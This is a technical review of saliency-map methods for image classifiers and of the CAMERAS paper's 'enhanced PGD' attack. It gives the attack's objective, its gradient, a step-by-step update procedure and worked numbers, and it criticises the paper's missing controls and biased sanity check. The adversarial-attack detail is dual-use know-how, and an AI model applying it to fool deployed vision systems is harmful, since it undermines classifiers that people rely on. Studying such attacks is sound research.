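| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet-50 | COCO14, ResNet-50 |
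|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image's centre | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% |
| Gradient map | 76.3% | 72.3% | 35.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Extremal Perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 56.5% |
| CAMERAS | 86.2% | 94.2% | 69.9% |

Many VOC07 objects are large and central, so always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6%. The gradient map barely improves on this for ResNet-50. CAMERAS is clearly the best method on ResNet-50, but with VGG16 on VOC07 it scores below Extremal Perturbations and slightly below Grad-CAM.

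The pointing game checks only the highest-scoring pixel in each map, so a map could pass even if its other scores were wrong. An attack that uses the map to decide where to change the image depends on all 50,176 scores. The supplement to *CAMERAS* makes a similar criticism and notes that a hit counts the same however much background the map includes.

The paper therefore introduces a second score, positive map density. Multiplying the image by the map darkens the pixels with low scores. Positive map density is the probability the model still gives to the correct class, divided by the map's average value. A map with an average of 0.2 that preserves a probability of 60% scores 3. On ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 and Grad-CAM 2.33. This suggests that CAMERAS captures the relevant evidence in a smaller area, though the darkened images are unlike those the model was trained on.

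### Does the map depend on the model?

A saliency map can highlight the object in an image without reflecting anything the model has learned. An edge detector, for instance, outlines a bird without using a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular saliency methods produced maps that looked strikingly similar to an edge detector's output, and proposed two tests to detect such methods.

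The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and recomputes the map after each replacement. If the map hardly changes while the network loses everything it has learned, the map cannot explain the network's decisions. The second test trains one network on correct labels and another on randomly shuffled labels, then compares their maps for the same images.

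Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and its maps did not change even when all the weights were random. It produces sharp pictures by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

Whether a method passes depends partly on how researchers compare the maps and which images they use. In the same study, the SSIM between Grad-CAM's original and randomised maps stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time Guided Backpropagation passed. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to the guided version.

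CAMERAS passes the weight test on ResNet because randomising only the final layer scrambles its map. This shows that the map depends on the model's weights, but it could still give pixels the wrong scores.

### How reliable are class activation maps?

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested saliency methods on a network they had trained so that it could not use the lower part of the image. Every pixel there should have scored zero, but most methods of the Grad-CAM family gave positive scores to pixels in that area.

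A model's owner can also make the maps misleading on purpose. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained fake-iris detectors to make Grad-CAM highlight the image's edges. These detectors were 97.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for detectors trained with maps drawn by people. Grad-CAM can be misled this way because it examines one logit, while softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same quantity to every logit can therefore change the map completely without changing any probability.

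Piland and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the average of the other logits from the class's logit. On ordinary ImageNet models, this gave almost exactly the same maps as Grad-CAM. After ResNet-50 was fine-tuned for on the order of an hour to make its maps misleading, the average squared change in the maps was 0.057 for the new method and 0.232 for Grad-CAM. They did not test CAMERAS, which also starts from a single class.

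Sharper maps are not always more accurate. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps were confined more tightly to the signer's fingers. When the researchers kept only the highlighted region, the model's confidence fell by an average of 97.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% for Grad-CAM. This test favors broader maps because they leave more of the picture visible. But Grad-CAM also did better when the researchers deleted pixels in order of their scores, so the model probably used the whole hand.

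A researcher who tests a saliency map by deleting pixels must replace them with something. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found in a study of breast scans that the choice of replacement substantially changed which methods ranked best. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, still lists standard evaluation as an open problem.

### Why explaining a prediction differs from changing it

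*CAMERAS* justifies using saliency in attacks by arguing that both tasks aim to find the pixels that most change the model's output. This is true of the gradient map when there are two classes whose logits are exact opposites, because any change that lowers one logit raises the other by the same amount. It is only partly true when there are more classes.

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, derive the difference. To change the prediction from the true class y to another class t, a perturbation must raise Z_t above Z_y. If the network is roughly linear near the image, this requires

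Σ_i δ_i (∂Z_t/∂x_i − ∂Z_y/∂x_i) > Z_y − Z_t

The perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that achieves this points in the direction ∇ₓZ_t − ∇ₓZ_y. The gradient map for the true class gives only the second term. In the following made-up example, an attacker wants to change the model's prediction from "dog" to "airplane" by altering three pixels.

| Pixel | Gradient of dog logit | Gradient of airplane logit | Airplane minus dog |
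|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Pixel 1 matters most for "dog" but is the least useful to the attacker, because changing it moves the "dog" and "airplane" logits by almost the same amount. Changing pixel 3 is nearly the best way to add evidence for "airplane", even though that pixel hardly matters for "dog".

The true class's gradient can still be enough for an untargeted attack. Mangla and colleagues reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers by changing every pixel value a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the true class's logit.

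Grad-CAM and CAMERAS maps also differ from the attacker's gradient because they multiply gradients by activations. A position where no feature is active therefore scores zero, even if a new feature there would change the prediction. Englebert and colleagues showed that pixels can matter in different ways. On VGG16, deleting the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, a refined gradient map, lowered the class probability faster than any other method's ranking did. But when they restored pixels to a blurred image in the same order, the probability recovered more slowly than with Grad-CAM's ranking.

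The gap widens when the attacker wants high confidence. A targeted attack that lowers the cross-entropy loss follows the direction

−∇ₓL(x, t) = Σ_{i≠t} F_i (∇ₓZ_t − ∇ₓZ_i)

The sum weights each rival class i by its current probability F_i. The true class dominates at first, but its influence disappears as its probability falls, and the attacker must then suppress the remaining rival classes.

Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as evidence that the method is robust to adversarial noise. For an attacker, this means the map can keep highlighting the dog long after "boxer" has stopped being a likely prediction.

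## How does enhanced PGD use the saliency map, and what did it achieve?

Enhanced PGD adds one term to the objective of a targeted PGD attack. The term grows when the perturbation falls on pixels with low saliency scores, so the attack tends to concentrate its changes on pixels with high scores. *CAMERAS* reports that this lowered the perturbation's norm by 56.5% on average, while ResNet-50 still gave the wrong class a probability of 99.99%. The paper does not specify which norm it measured and omits most of the attack's settings, so it is hard to tell how much the reduction would change what a viewer sees.

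### The objective

The attack searches for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise L(x + δ, y_LL) + β‖δ ⊙ (1 − Ψ)‖₂

The original paper writes p for δ. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the least likely class, the one the model ranks last on the clean image. Plain targeted PGD minimises the same loss, so without the second term the two attacks are identical.

In the second term, Ψ is the CAMERAS map for the class that the model predicts on the clean image, with a score from 0 to 1 for every pixel. The weight w = 1 − Ψ is therefore small for salient pixels and large for the rest. The symbol ⊙ denotes multiplying the change to each pixel by that pixel's weight, which is the same for all three colour values. The ℓ2 norm of the result measures how much of the perturbation lies outside the salient pixels. The factor β controls the trade-off between the loss and avoiding such changes.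 Jalwana and colleagues chose β = 50 empirically.

An earlier example compared changing 10,000 values of a photograph by 2/255 with changing all 150,528 values by 8/255. The larger perturbation was better for plain PGD because its loss was lower by 0.0001. Suppose the 10,000 values have a saliency of 0.9 and all the others have a saliency of 0. The penalty is then 3.9 for the small perturbation and 588 for the large one, so the small one is better under the enhanced objective. If the small perturbation changed only pixels with a saliency of 0, its penalty would be 39.

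### How does the penalty change each step?

PGD needs the gradient of the whole objective, which is the sum of the loss gradient and the penalty gradient. The penalty's norm is the square root of Σ_j w_j²δ_j². Differentiating it with respect to one entry δ_i gives w_i²δ_i divided by that same norm, so the penalty's gradient is

β(w² ⊙ δ) / ‖w ⊙ δ‖₂

where w² means that each weight is squared separately.

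If a two-pixel image has δ = (0.03, 0.04) and saliencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are w = (0.1, 0.9). The weighted perturbation is (0.003, 0.036), and its length is about 0.0361. The entries of w² ⊙ δ are 0.0003 and 0.0324. Dividing them by the length and multiplying by 50 gives a penalty gradient of about 0.4 for the salient pixel and 45 for the other. The second pixel's change is only a third larger than the first's, but its penalty gradient is 108 times as large, mostly because the weights are squared.

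*CAMERAS* gives the objective and states that PGD solves it, without printing the update. With the usual ℓ∞ step, the attack runs as follows:

1. Classify the clean image, and note the predicted class and the least likely class.
2. Compute the saliency map Ψ for the predicted class, and set w = 1 − Ψ.
3. Start from a random perturbation in the epsilon ball.
4. Add the gradient of the loss for the least likely class to the penalty gradient.
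5. Subtract α times the sign of this sum from δ.
6. Project δ onto the epsilon ball, and clip the image to valid pixel values.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the least likely class has the required probability or the steps run out.

A start from zero would need a special rule, because the formula for the penalty gradient then divides zero by zero.

The next table continues the two-pixel example with a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 12/255, or about 0.047. For simplicity, the loss gradient stays at −10 for both pixels, so brightening either one lowers the loss. Each step therefore brightens a pixel if its penalty gradient is below 10 and darkens it if above 10.

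| After step | Change in salient pixel | Its penalty gradient | Change in other pixel | Its penalty gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 44.8 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.7 | 0.030 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 1.3 | 0.020 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 2.3 | 0.010 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 5.0 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 2.3 | 0.010 | 39.9 |

The salient pixel rises to the limit and stays there. The other pixel returns to zero, where its penalty gradient is zero, so the loss gradient moves it away again by one step. It then alternates between 0 and 0.010. So sign steps leave some noise on non-salient pixels, up to about the step size, however large β is.

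An attack that could take steps of any size would settle where the two gradients cancel. For a pixel that has not reached the limit, this happens at

δ_i = −(‖w ⊙ δ‖₂ / β) · g_i / w_i²

where g_i is the loss gradient for that pixel. If two pixels have the same loss gradient, the more salient one therefore gets the larger change:

| Saliency Ψ | Weight w | w² | Change relative to a pixel with Ψ = 0 |
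|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | limited only by the ball |

Enhanced PGD therefore treats a pixel with a medium saliency score much more like an irrelevant pixel than like one of the most salient pixels.

The penalty uses the norm rather than its square, which matters for small perturbations. If the attacker shrinks δ to a tenth of its size, the penalty gradient stays the same. With a squared norm, the gradient would also fall to a tenth, and the penalty on small remaining changes would be close to zero.

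The loss gradient, by contrast, shrinks as the attack succeeds, falling about a hundredfold between 99% and 99.99% confidence. If the attack continues past 99.99%, it will mostly remove changes from non-salient pixels until the confidence drops and the loss gradient recovers. Stopping as soon as the attack reaches 99.99% prevents this final reduction.

### How strict is a β of 50?

The penalty exempts only pixels with a saliency of exactly 1, although Jalwana and colleagues write that it lets the perturbation grow freely in salient regions. Changing any other pixel adds to the penalty, and these additions accumulate over a whole image.

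If the model gives the least likely class a probability of one in a billion on the clean photograph, the loss is 20.7, and no perturbation can lower it by more than that. Changing every value by one level (1/255) adds a penalty of 76 if all the pixels have a saliency of 0, so any attack that does this scores worse on the enhanced objective than the clean photograph. Changing 19% of the values by 12/255 also scores worse, because it adds a penalty of about 40 even if all of those values have a saliency of 0.9.

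On this reading, the added term penalises the size of the perturbation heavily at almost every pixel, and less at salient ones. Some of the reduction in norm could then come simply from penalising size, regardless of which pixels the map marks as salient.

The calculation assumes pixel values between 0 and 1 and a norm that adds up over the whole image. The *CAMERAS* code for computing saliency maps standardises the pixel values, partly by dividing them by about 0.23. If the attack measures the perturbation after this step, both the changes and the penalty are more than four times as large. If the attack averages the squared changes instead of adding them, the penalty is 388 times smaller and the loss dominates. The paper does not make clear which calculation the attack uses, so anyone repeating it with β = 50 may get a considerably stricter or looser penalty than the original.

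### Other attacks with similar names

A year before *CAMERAS*, Deng and Karam (2020) used the same name for an unrelated attack in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Enhanced Projected Gradient Descent*. Their attack computes a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images. The attack goes through a set of training images and accumulates small updates to that pattern.

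Deng and Karam computed those updates with PGD instead of DeepFool, the weaker attack an earlier method had used, and added momentum. Their method does not use a saliency map. In *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) later tested it on classifiers of materials and surfaces, with pixel changes limited to 10 levels out of 255. On a collection of 47 textures, the average fooling rate over four networks was 78.7%, compared with 33.5% for the DeepFool version. They tuned their own attack's settings but left the other attacks at their defaults.

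Saliency-Guided PGD, from *MS-GAGA* (2025), sounds closer to the CAMERAS attack but works differently. It alters AI-generated images to fool detectors of such images, and it multiplies each sign step by a gradient map:

x ← x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ⊙ M

M holds the absolute values of the loss gradient on the unaltered image. If the attack starts from that image, its first step is a raw gradient step, because multiplying the gradient's sign by its magnitude gives the gradient. Pixels with small gradients change slowly, but unlike the CAMERAS penalty, the formula doesn't move them back toward their original values.

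*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses "PGD enhancement" to mean the opposite of an attack. It runs PGD in reverse, with steps that lower the loss for the label y, which makes the image easier for the model to classify.

### The reported results

Jalwana and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Adding the saliency term reduced the average norm of the perturbation by 56.5% when they held the fooling confidence at 99.99%.

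The test used enough images that chance or a few easy photographs are unlikely to explain the difference. The least likely class is also a hard target, and Jalwana and colleagues compared the two attacks at equal confidence, which a fair test requires.

*CAMERAS* states that the saliency term "drastically reduces visual perceptibility", and its evidence is a set of example images. The paper shows photographs attacked at an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255, chosen for clarity. The supplement adds more pairs of plain and enhanced attacks for three classifiers, again at 12/255 and 99.99% confidence. These show that the effect can occur on more than one network. The examples cannot show how often it occurs, because there is no account of how the researchers picked the photographs.

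The 56.5% figure is for ResNet-50 alone. The paper also states that the same approach would improve other attacks, but it tests only PGD.

### What does a 56.5% lower norm look like?

Suppose plain PGD changes every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by the full 12/255, which is close to what sign steps produce.

The ℓ2 length of such a perturbation is 12/255 × 388, or 18.3. Reducing it by 56.5% leaves 7.9. At least three quite different perturbations have this length:

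- noise of 12 levels on 19% of the pixels and none elsewhere
- noise of 5.2 levels on every pixel
- noise of 12 levels on 10% of the pixels and 3.8 levels on the rest

For the first, the share is 0.435² = 0.19, because the ℓ2 norm grows with the square root of the number of changed values. The changed pixels would fill a square of about 97 × 97. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, all of the noise could be on the bird and none in the sky. Noise spread evenly at 5.2 levels would still make the sky grainy, though less so than before.

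PSNR cannot distinguish these cases. It rises from 26.5 to 33.8 decibels for all of them.

It is also not obvious whether concentrated or spread-out noise would be easier to see. In Sen and colleagues' study, viewers of a panda photograph noticed a change to a central square of 101 × 101 pixels at a median of 6 levels, and a change to the whole image at 9.5 levels. By those thresholds, 12 levels on a square of similar size would be visible, while 5.2 levels over the whole image would not. However, the study tested only one photograph, and the change was not PGD noise. On rough fur, the concentrated noise might well be harder to see.

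The interpretation also depends on which norm Jalwana and colleagues measured. The table shows two ways each norm could fall by 56.5% from the same starting point.

| Norm | Noise of 12 levels on part of the image | Even noise on every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 19% of pixels | 5.2 levels |
| ℓ1 | 43.5% of pixels | 5.2 levels |
| ℓ0 | 43.5% of pixels | no reduction |
| ℓ∞ | no reduction | 5.2 levels |

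The figure most likely refers to the ℓ2 norm, since the penalty uses it. The ℓ∞ norm is the least likely, because the example images for both attacks have the same ℓ∞ limit, and a perturbation that grows on salient pixels will tend to reach that limit somewhere. If the figure refers to the ℓ1 norm, the enhanced attack could be covering more than twice as much of the image as the ℓ2 reading suggests.

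Jalwana and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by also reporting, for example, the share of the squared perturbation that lies on the most salient fifth of the pixels. That share would be 20% for evenly spread noise and close to 100% for noise concentrated on those pixels.

### What do the paper and supplement leave out?

*CAMERAS* refers readers to its supplement for more details of the attack. The supplement has a few lines on it, with the example images, the limit and the confidence. The instructions for the published code cover only how to compute a saliency map. Neither the paper nor the supplement gives:

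- the norm behind the 56.5% figure, or how much the reduction varied between images
- the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the stopping rule
- whether every image reached 99.99% or the images averaged 99.99%
- a test of plain PGD with an ordinary penalty on the norm
- a test of the same attack with a different saliency map or a random one
- any perceptual metric, such as SSIM or LPIPS
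- any judgements by human viewers

The step size and the stopping rule can change the norm by as much as the saliency term did. In *PGD-Imp*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) attacked ResNet-50 without a saliency map, using a limit of 2 levels and up to 100 steps. They varied the step size during the attack, with all the steps adding up to the limit, and stopped once the model's answer was wrong.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Success rate | ℓ2 norm | Reduction |
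|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 100.0% | 2.44 | – |
| With varying step size | 99.9% | 1.75 | 28% |
| With early stopping | 100.0% | 1.60 | 34% |
| With both | 99.9% | 0.86 | 65% |

The 65% is not directly comparable with the 56.5% in *CAMERAS*, because Li and colleagues' attack accepts any wrong class and stops just after the prediction changes, long before 99.99% confidence. Still, if plain PGD ran for a fixed number of steps in the CAMERAS comparison and enhanced PGD stopped once it reached the required confidence, some of the reduction would come from the stopping rule.

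The most important omission is the ordinary norm penalty. Setting every weight to 1 turns the enhanced objective into

minimise L(x + δ, y_LL) + β‖δ‖₂

This penalises the size of the perturbation regardless of where it falls. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack had a similar objective. Plain PGD has no such term and tends to use its whole budget, so almost any penalty on size should lower the perturbation's norm. Comparing enhanced PGD with plain PGD therefore tests the combined effect of the penalty and the map.

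There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the map lowers the ℓ2 norm. Restricting the attack to salient pixels cannot reduce the norm of the smallest perturbation that brings the least likely class to 99.99%, because an attacker who may change any pixel could use the same perturbation. A soft penalty cannot reduce it either, since it can only steer the attack away from the smallest perturbation. In practice, no attack is certain to find the smallest perturbation, so the map could still help by making the search easier. It could also make the change harder to see without making it smaller.

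Restricting an attack to the most salient regions of an image can increase the distortion. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) used an attack that penalises the size of its perturbation to make a classifier label a photograph of a flatworm as a "knot". When they allowed changes only in the regions that a class activation map marked as most important for "flatworm", the largest ℓ2 distortion in any part of the image rose from 0.25 to 1.2.

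Xu and colleagues explain that the original perturbation had mainly added evidence for "knot", and that the useful places to add it lay outside the flatworm's region. Their example shows that restricting an attack to the pixels behind the current prediction can make the perturbation larger, when the original attack was already trying to keep it small. Enhanced PGD also combines a map for the predicted class with an attack toward another class, but the increase may be smaller because it is less restrictive than Xu and colleagues' hard mask and uses a finer map.

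### Why does the adversarial sanity check favour CAMERAS?

Jalwana and colleagues also used enhanced PGD to test saliency maps. The supplement to *CAMERAS* presents the test as a sanity check that examines individual pixels. The idea is that undoing an attack at the most important pixels should restore the model's original answer quickly. The test has five steps:

1. Attack an image with enhanced PGD.
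2. Compute the saliency map that is to be tested.
3. Replace the attacked pixels with the original ones, starting with the pixel that has the highest score in the map.
4. Record the probability of the true class as the restoration proceeds, and stop after 10% of the pixels.
5. Plot the probability against the number of restored pixels, and measure the area under the curve.

With an ideal map, the probability would return almost at once to its value on the clean image. The ideal area is therefore that probability times the number of restored pixels. The score is the shortfall from this ideal:

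score = (ideal area − measured area) / ideal area

A lower score is better. For a 224 × 224 image, the test restores about 5,018 pixels. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 90% on the clean image, so the ideal area is about 4,516. If the probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 90% over the whole test, the measured area is half the ideal, and the score is 0.5. If it rises in a straight line to 90% over the first fifth of the restored pixels and stays there, the score is 0.1.

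CAMERAS maps got lower scores than Grad-CAM maps on the images shown in the supplement, and their curves rose more steeply. Jalwana and colleagues take this to confirm that the CAMERAS scores are more accurate.

But the attack in the first step uses CAMERAS maps to decide where to put the perturbation, so the largest changes tend to lie on the pixels with the highest CAMERAS scores. Restoring pixels in the order of the CAMERAS map removes these changes first, while the 10% restored in Grad-CAM's order includes pixels that the attack hardly changed. CAMERAS would have an advantage here even if its map were no better than Grad-CAM's at finding the pixels the model relies on.

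A meaningless map could pass the test in the same way. Suppose someone marks a random 10% of the pixels as salient, and enhanced PGD fools the model while keeping nearly all its changes on them. Restoring those pixels undoes nearly the whole attack, so the model returns to its original answer by the end of the test. A CAMERAS map tested on the same image would probably do worse, because the attack would have changed only about a tenth of the restored pixels.

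A fair test would use plain PGD, which changes nearly all pixels by similar amounts and so does not depend on any of the maps. Alternatively, the researchers could attack each image once with the CAMERAS map and once with the Grad-CAM map, then test both maps on both attacked images. If CAMERAS also restored the prediction faster on the images attacked with Grad-CAM's map, that would be evidence in its favour.

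## Does the improvement come from the saliency map?

The saliency map probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Experiments on related attacks show that the choice of pixels matters, but enhanced PGD also penalises the size of the perturbation, which could lower the norm even without the map. Nobody appears to have published a test of enhanced PGD that separates the two effects.

### Three explanations and what they predict

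Enhanced PGD differs from plain PGD in several ways, and each could explain the lower norm. The saliency map may identify the pixels where a given change affects the prediction most. Alternatively, confining the perturbation to an arbitrary part of the image may work equally well. Or any pressure toward a smaller perturbation may help, because plain PGD has none.

Two modified attacks would distinguish these explanations. One uses the same saliency scores but assigns them to the wrong pixels. The other penalises changes to all pixels equally. The table shows how much each attack should lower the norm compared with plain PGD if only one explanation is true.

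| Explanation | CAMERAS map | Scores on the wrong pixels | Equal penalty everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map finds the right pixels | a lot | little | little |
| Any confinement helps | a lot | a lot | little |
| Any pressure on size helps | a lot | a lot | a lot |

The explanations could also each be partly true.

A rough calculation shows how good the chosen pixels must be. Suppose an attack changes every value by the same amount, as plain PGD nearly does, and a second attack changes only a fraction f of the values. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the second attack needs the following ℓ2 norm to raise the loss equally, relative to the first:

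ratio = (G / G_S) / √f

G is the average magnitude of the gradient entries over the whole image, and G_S is the average over the chosen values. For a random 17% of the values, G_S is about equal to G, so the ℓ2 norm should be 2.4 times as large as when the attack can change the whole image. Restricting the attack to 17% of the values lowers the norm only if G_S is more than 2.4 times G.

*GreedyPixel* (2025) uses similar reasoning to justify the pixel order in its attack. The attack changes pixels one at a time, starting with those that have the largest gradients on a substitute model. According to the paper, this order still beats a random one if the substitute's gradients point roughly the same way as the target model's.

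### Does it matter which part of the image changes?

In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) confined an attack to simple regions chosen without a saliency map. They used a hard mask, which multiplies each step by 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The regions were a square at the centre of the image, a frame around its edge, and pixels scattered at random. Each came in three sizes, covering about 17%, 28% and 45% of the image.

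The attack took up to 250 sign steps of 0.004, about one level out of 255, with no limit on the total change. The researchers computed each perturbation on one network and required it to fool a second network as well. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm for the smallest regions.

| Attacked network → second network | Whole image | Centre | Random pixels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → VGG-16 | 7.35 | 6.55 | 8.11 | 9.86 |
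| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 6.39 | 5.33 | 7.41 | 10.1 |
| VGG-16 → AlexNet | 6.91 | 4.01 | 5.20 | 6.07 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 3.62 | 3.41 | 4.43 | 4.64 |
| ResNet-50 → AlexNet | 6.79 | 3.54 | 4.59 | 4.77 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 3.76 | 2.79 | 3.81 | 4.32 |

For every pair of networks, attacks on the centre needed a perturbation 19% to 28% smaller than attacks on random pixels. Attacks on the frame needed the largest. A likely reason for the centre's advantage is that photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The fact that its pixels are next to each other can't explain the advantage alone, since those in the frame are too.

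Restricting the attack to random pixels produced a smaller perturbation than attacking the whole image only when AlexNet was the second network. In the other four cases the perturbation was larger, which counts against the idea that restricting the attack to any subset of pixels lowers the norm.

Confining the perturbation raised the average ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest single change, even where it lowered the ℓ2 norm. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the average ℓ∞ norm was 0.02 for the whole image, 0.06 for the small centre square and 0.08 for random pixels. However, Ozbulak and colleagues found that 43% of individual confined perturbations had a lower ℓ∞ norm than their unconfined counterparts.

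The comparison with the whole image has a serious weakness because the average norms cover different sets of images. All the starting images fooled both networks under the unconfined attack, but on average only 76% still did so after confinement, and the reported norms leave out the rest. Suppose half the images need an unconfined perturbation with a norm of 2 and the other half need 6, for an average of 4. If a mask increases every norm by 20% and the harder half no longer fool the second network, the average over the remaining images is 2.4. The mask then seems to cut the norm by 40%, although it increased the norm for every image.

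Coarse steps also put the unconfined attack at a disadvantage. One step over the whole image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.55, while a step in the small square has a length of 0.62. The unconfined attack can therefore overshoot the smallest successful perturbation by more. This does not affect the comparison between the centre and random pixels, because their steps have nearly the same length.

The results for larger squares suggest that such problems are real. In the ResNet-50 to VGG-16 case, the average norm rose from 2.79 for the smallest square to 3.70 for the middle one and 4.65 for the largest, which is higher than when the attack could change the whole image. A perfect attack would never require a larger perturbation on the same image when it was allowed to change more pixels.

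### What does confinement cost?

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, tested central masks on Inception v3 with 50 photographs from nine ImageNet classes. Their version of PGD used a limit of 0.02 and steps of 0.01. They counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image within 250 steps. The table shows every measure except the success rate as a percentage change from the unmasked attack.

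| Share of pixels allowed | Success rate | Average change per value | Range of changes | Steps needed | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| 75% | 100% | −20.7% | +41% | +66% | −0.02% |
| 50% | 84% | −42.6% | +83% | +392% | −0.01% |
| 25% | 36% | −70.3% | +289% | +2,258% | +0.12% |

With a quarter of the pixels available, PGD failed on almost two thirds of the images and needed about 24 times as many steps.

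The average change fell by 70% because the mask left most of the picture untouched. Noise of unchanged strength on a quarter of the pixels would have lowered the average by 75%, so the changes inside the mask must have been about 19% larger than before.

The abstract reports higher PSNR and better SSIM for confined attacks. For PGD, both scores changed very little, falling with the two larger masks and rising with the smallest. The FGSM results fit the abstract better, with SSIM rising by 8.7% with the smallest mask. But FGSM's success rate fell from 76% to 22%, even though the researchers counted any drop of at least 50% in the original class's confidence as a success.

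The table's 289% increase in the perturbation's range is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. The range is the difference between the perturbation's largest and smallest entries. A single sign step of 0.01 normally gives a range of 0.02, and a limit of 0.02 allows at most 0.04, so the range could at most double. The attack may not have enforced its limit, or the researchers may have measured the noise on a different scale.

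Reddy and Gujral did not test random pixels or an off-centre region, so their results cannot separate the effect of targeting the centre from the effect of confining the attack to fewer pixels. They do show that a hard mask can make an attack much slower and less reliable. Enhanced PGD's soft penalty should hinder the attack less, since the attack can still use other pixels when necessary.

### Do salient pixels beat random ones?

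Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, compared pixels chosen with Integrated Gradients, the refined gradient map described earlier, with pixels chosen at random. Changing the salient pixels raised the classifier's loss more at every mask size tested. On CIFAR-10, 60-step PGD succeeded on 99.87% of images when it could change every pixel and on 98.64% when it could change only the most salient 40%. The success rate of single-step FGSM fell from 84.4% to 76.1% under the same restriction, so repeated steps made up for most of the effect of changing fewer pixels.

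These results support using the map to find where changes are effective. But Hu and colleagues compared loss and attack success at a fixed perturbation limit. They did not compare the perturbation sizes needed to reach a fixed confidence.

The choice of map also matters, and the map that best explains a prediction may be a poor guide to changing it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's output. The paper also reports attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, with PGD restricted to the top 5% of pixels from each of six saliency methods and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table compares SEAMS with Integrated Gradients on the network ViT-B/16. Its last column comes from a separate test that kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest.

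| Map | PGD success on top 5% of pixels | Class probability from top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 98.8% | 51.0% |

SEAMS was much better at finding pixels that preserve the prediction, but the attack succeeded least often on those pixels. Positive map density, one of the scores used to promote CAMERAS, is also higher for maps that preserve the original prediction, so a high score does not show that a map is good for an attack. The experiment had no random mask, so it cannot show how much any of the six maps improved on chance.

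### What happens when the total change is fixed?

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, came closest to separating the effect of the saliency map from the effect of confinement. They gave every attack the same ℓ1 budget, which allowed an average change of 4 levels out of 255 per value, so an attack could change some pixels more only by changing others less. Each value also had its own limit of about 12 levels.

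Their map M comes from the gradient of the true class's logit on the clean image. They average its magnitude over the three colours, cap extreme scores and rescale the map so that its average is 1. The attack then maximises the loss plus a reward for placing changes where M is high:

maximise L(x + δ, y) + λR(δ)

R(δ) = (1 / nb) Σ_i (M_i − 1) √(δ_i² + τ²)

Here n is the number of values, b is the allowed average change, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The square root approximates |δ_i|, and the small constant τ smooths the sharp corner at zero.

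Subtracting 1 from M means that changes to pixels of above-average importance increase the reward, while changes to pixels of below-average importance reduce it. The table shows three ways to distribute the same budget across a made-up four-pixel image. Changes are measured in levels, and τ is ignored.

| Pixel | M | M − 1 | Even change | Mostly important pixels | Mostly unimportant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
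| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Reward R | | | 0 | 1.1 | −0.75 |

The centred reward is zero for the even perturbation, whatever its size. Unlike enhanced PGD's penalty, it therefore doesn't favour larger or smaller perturbations in general, so any improvement has to come from where the changes are made.

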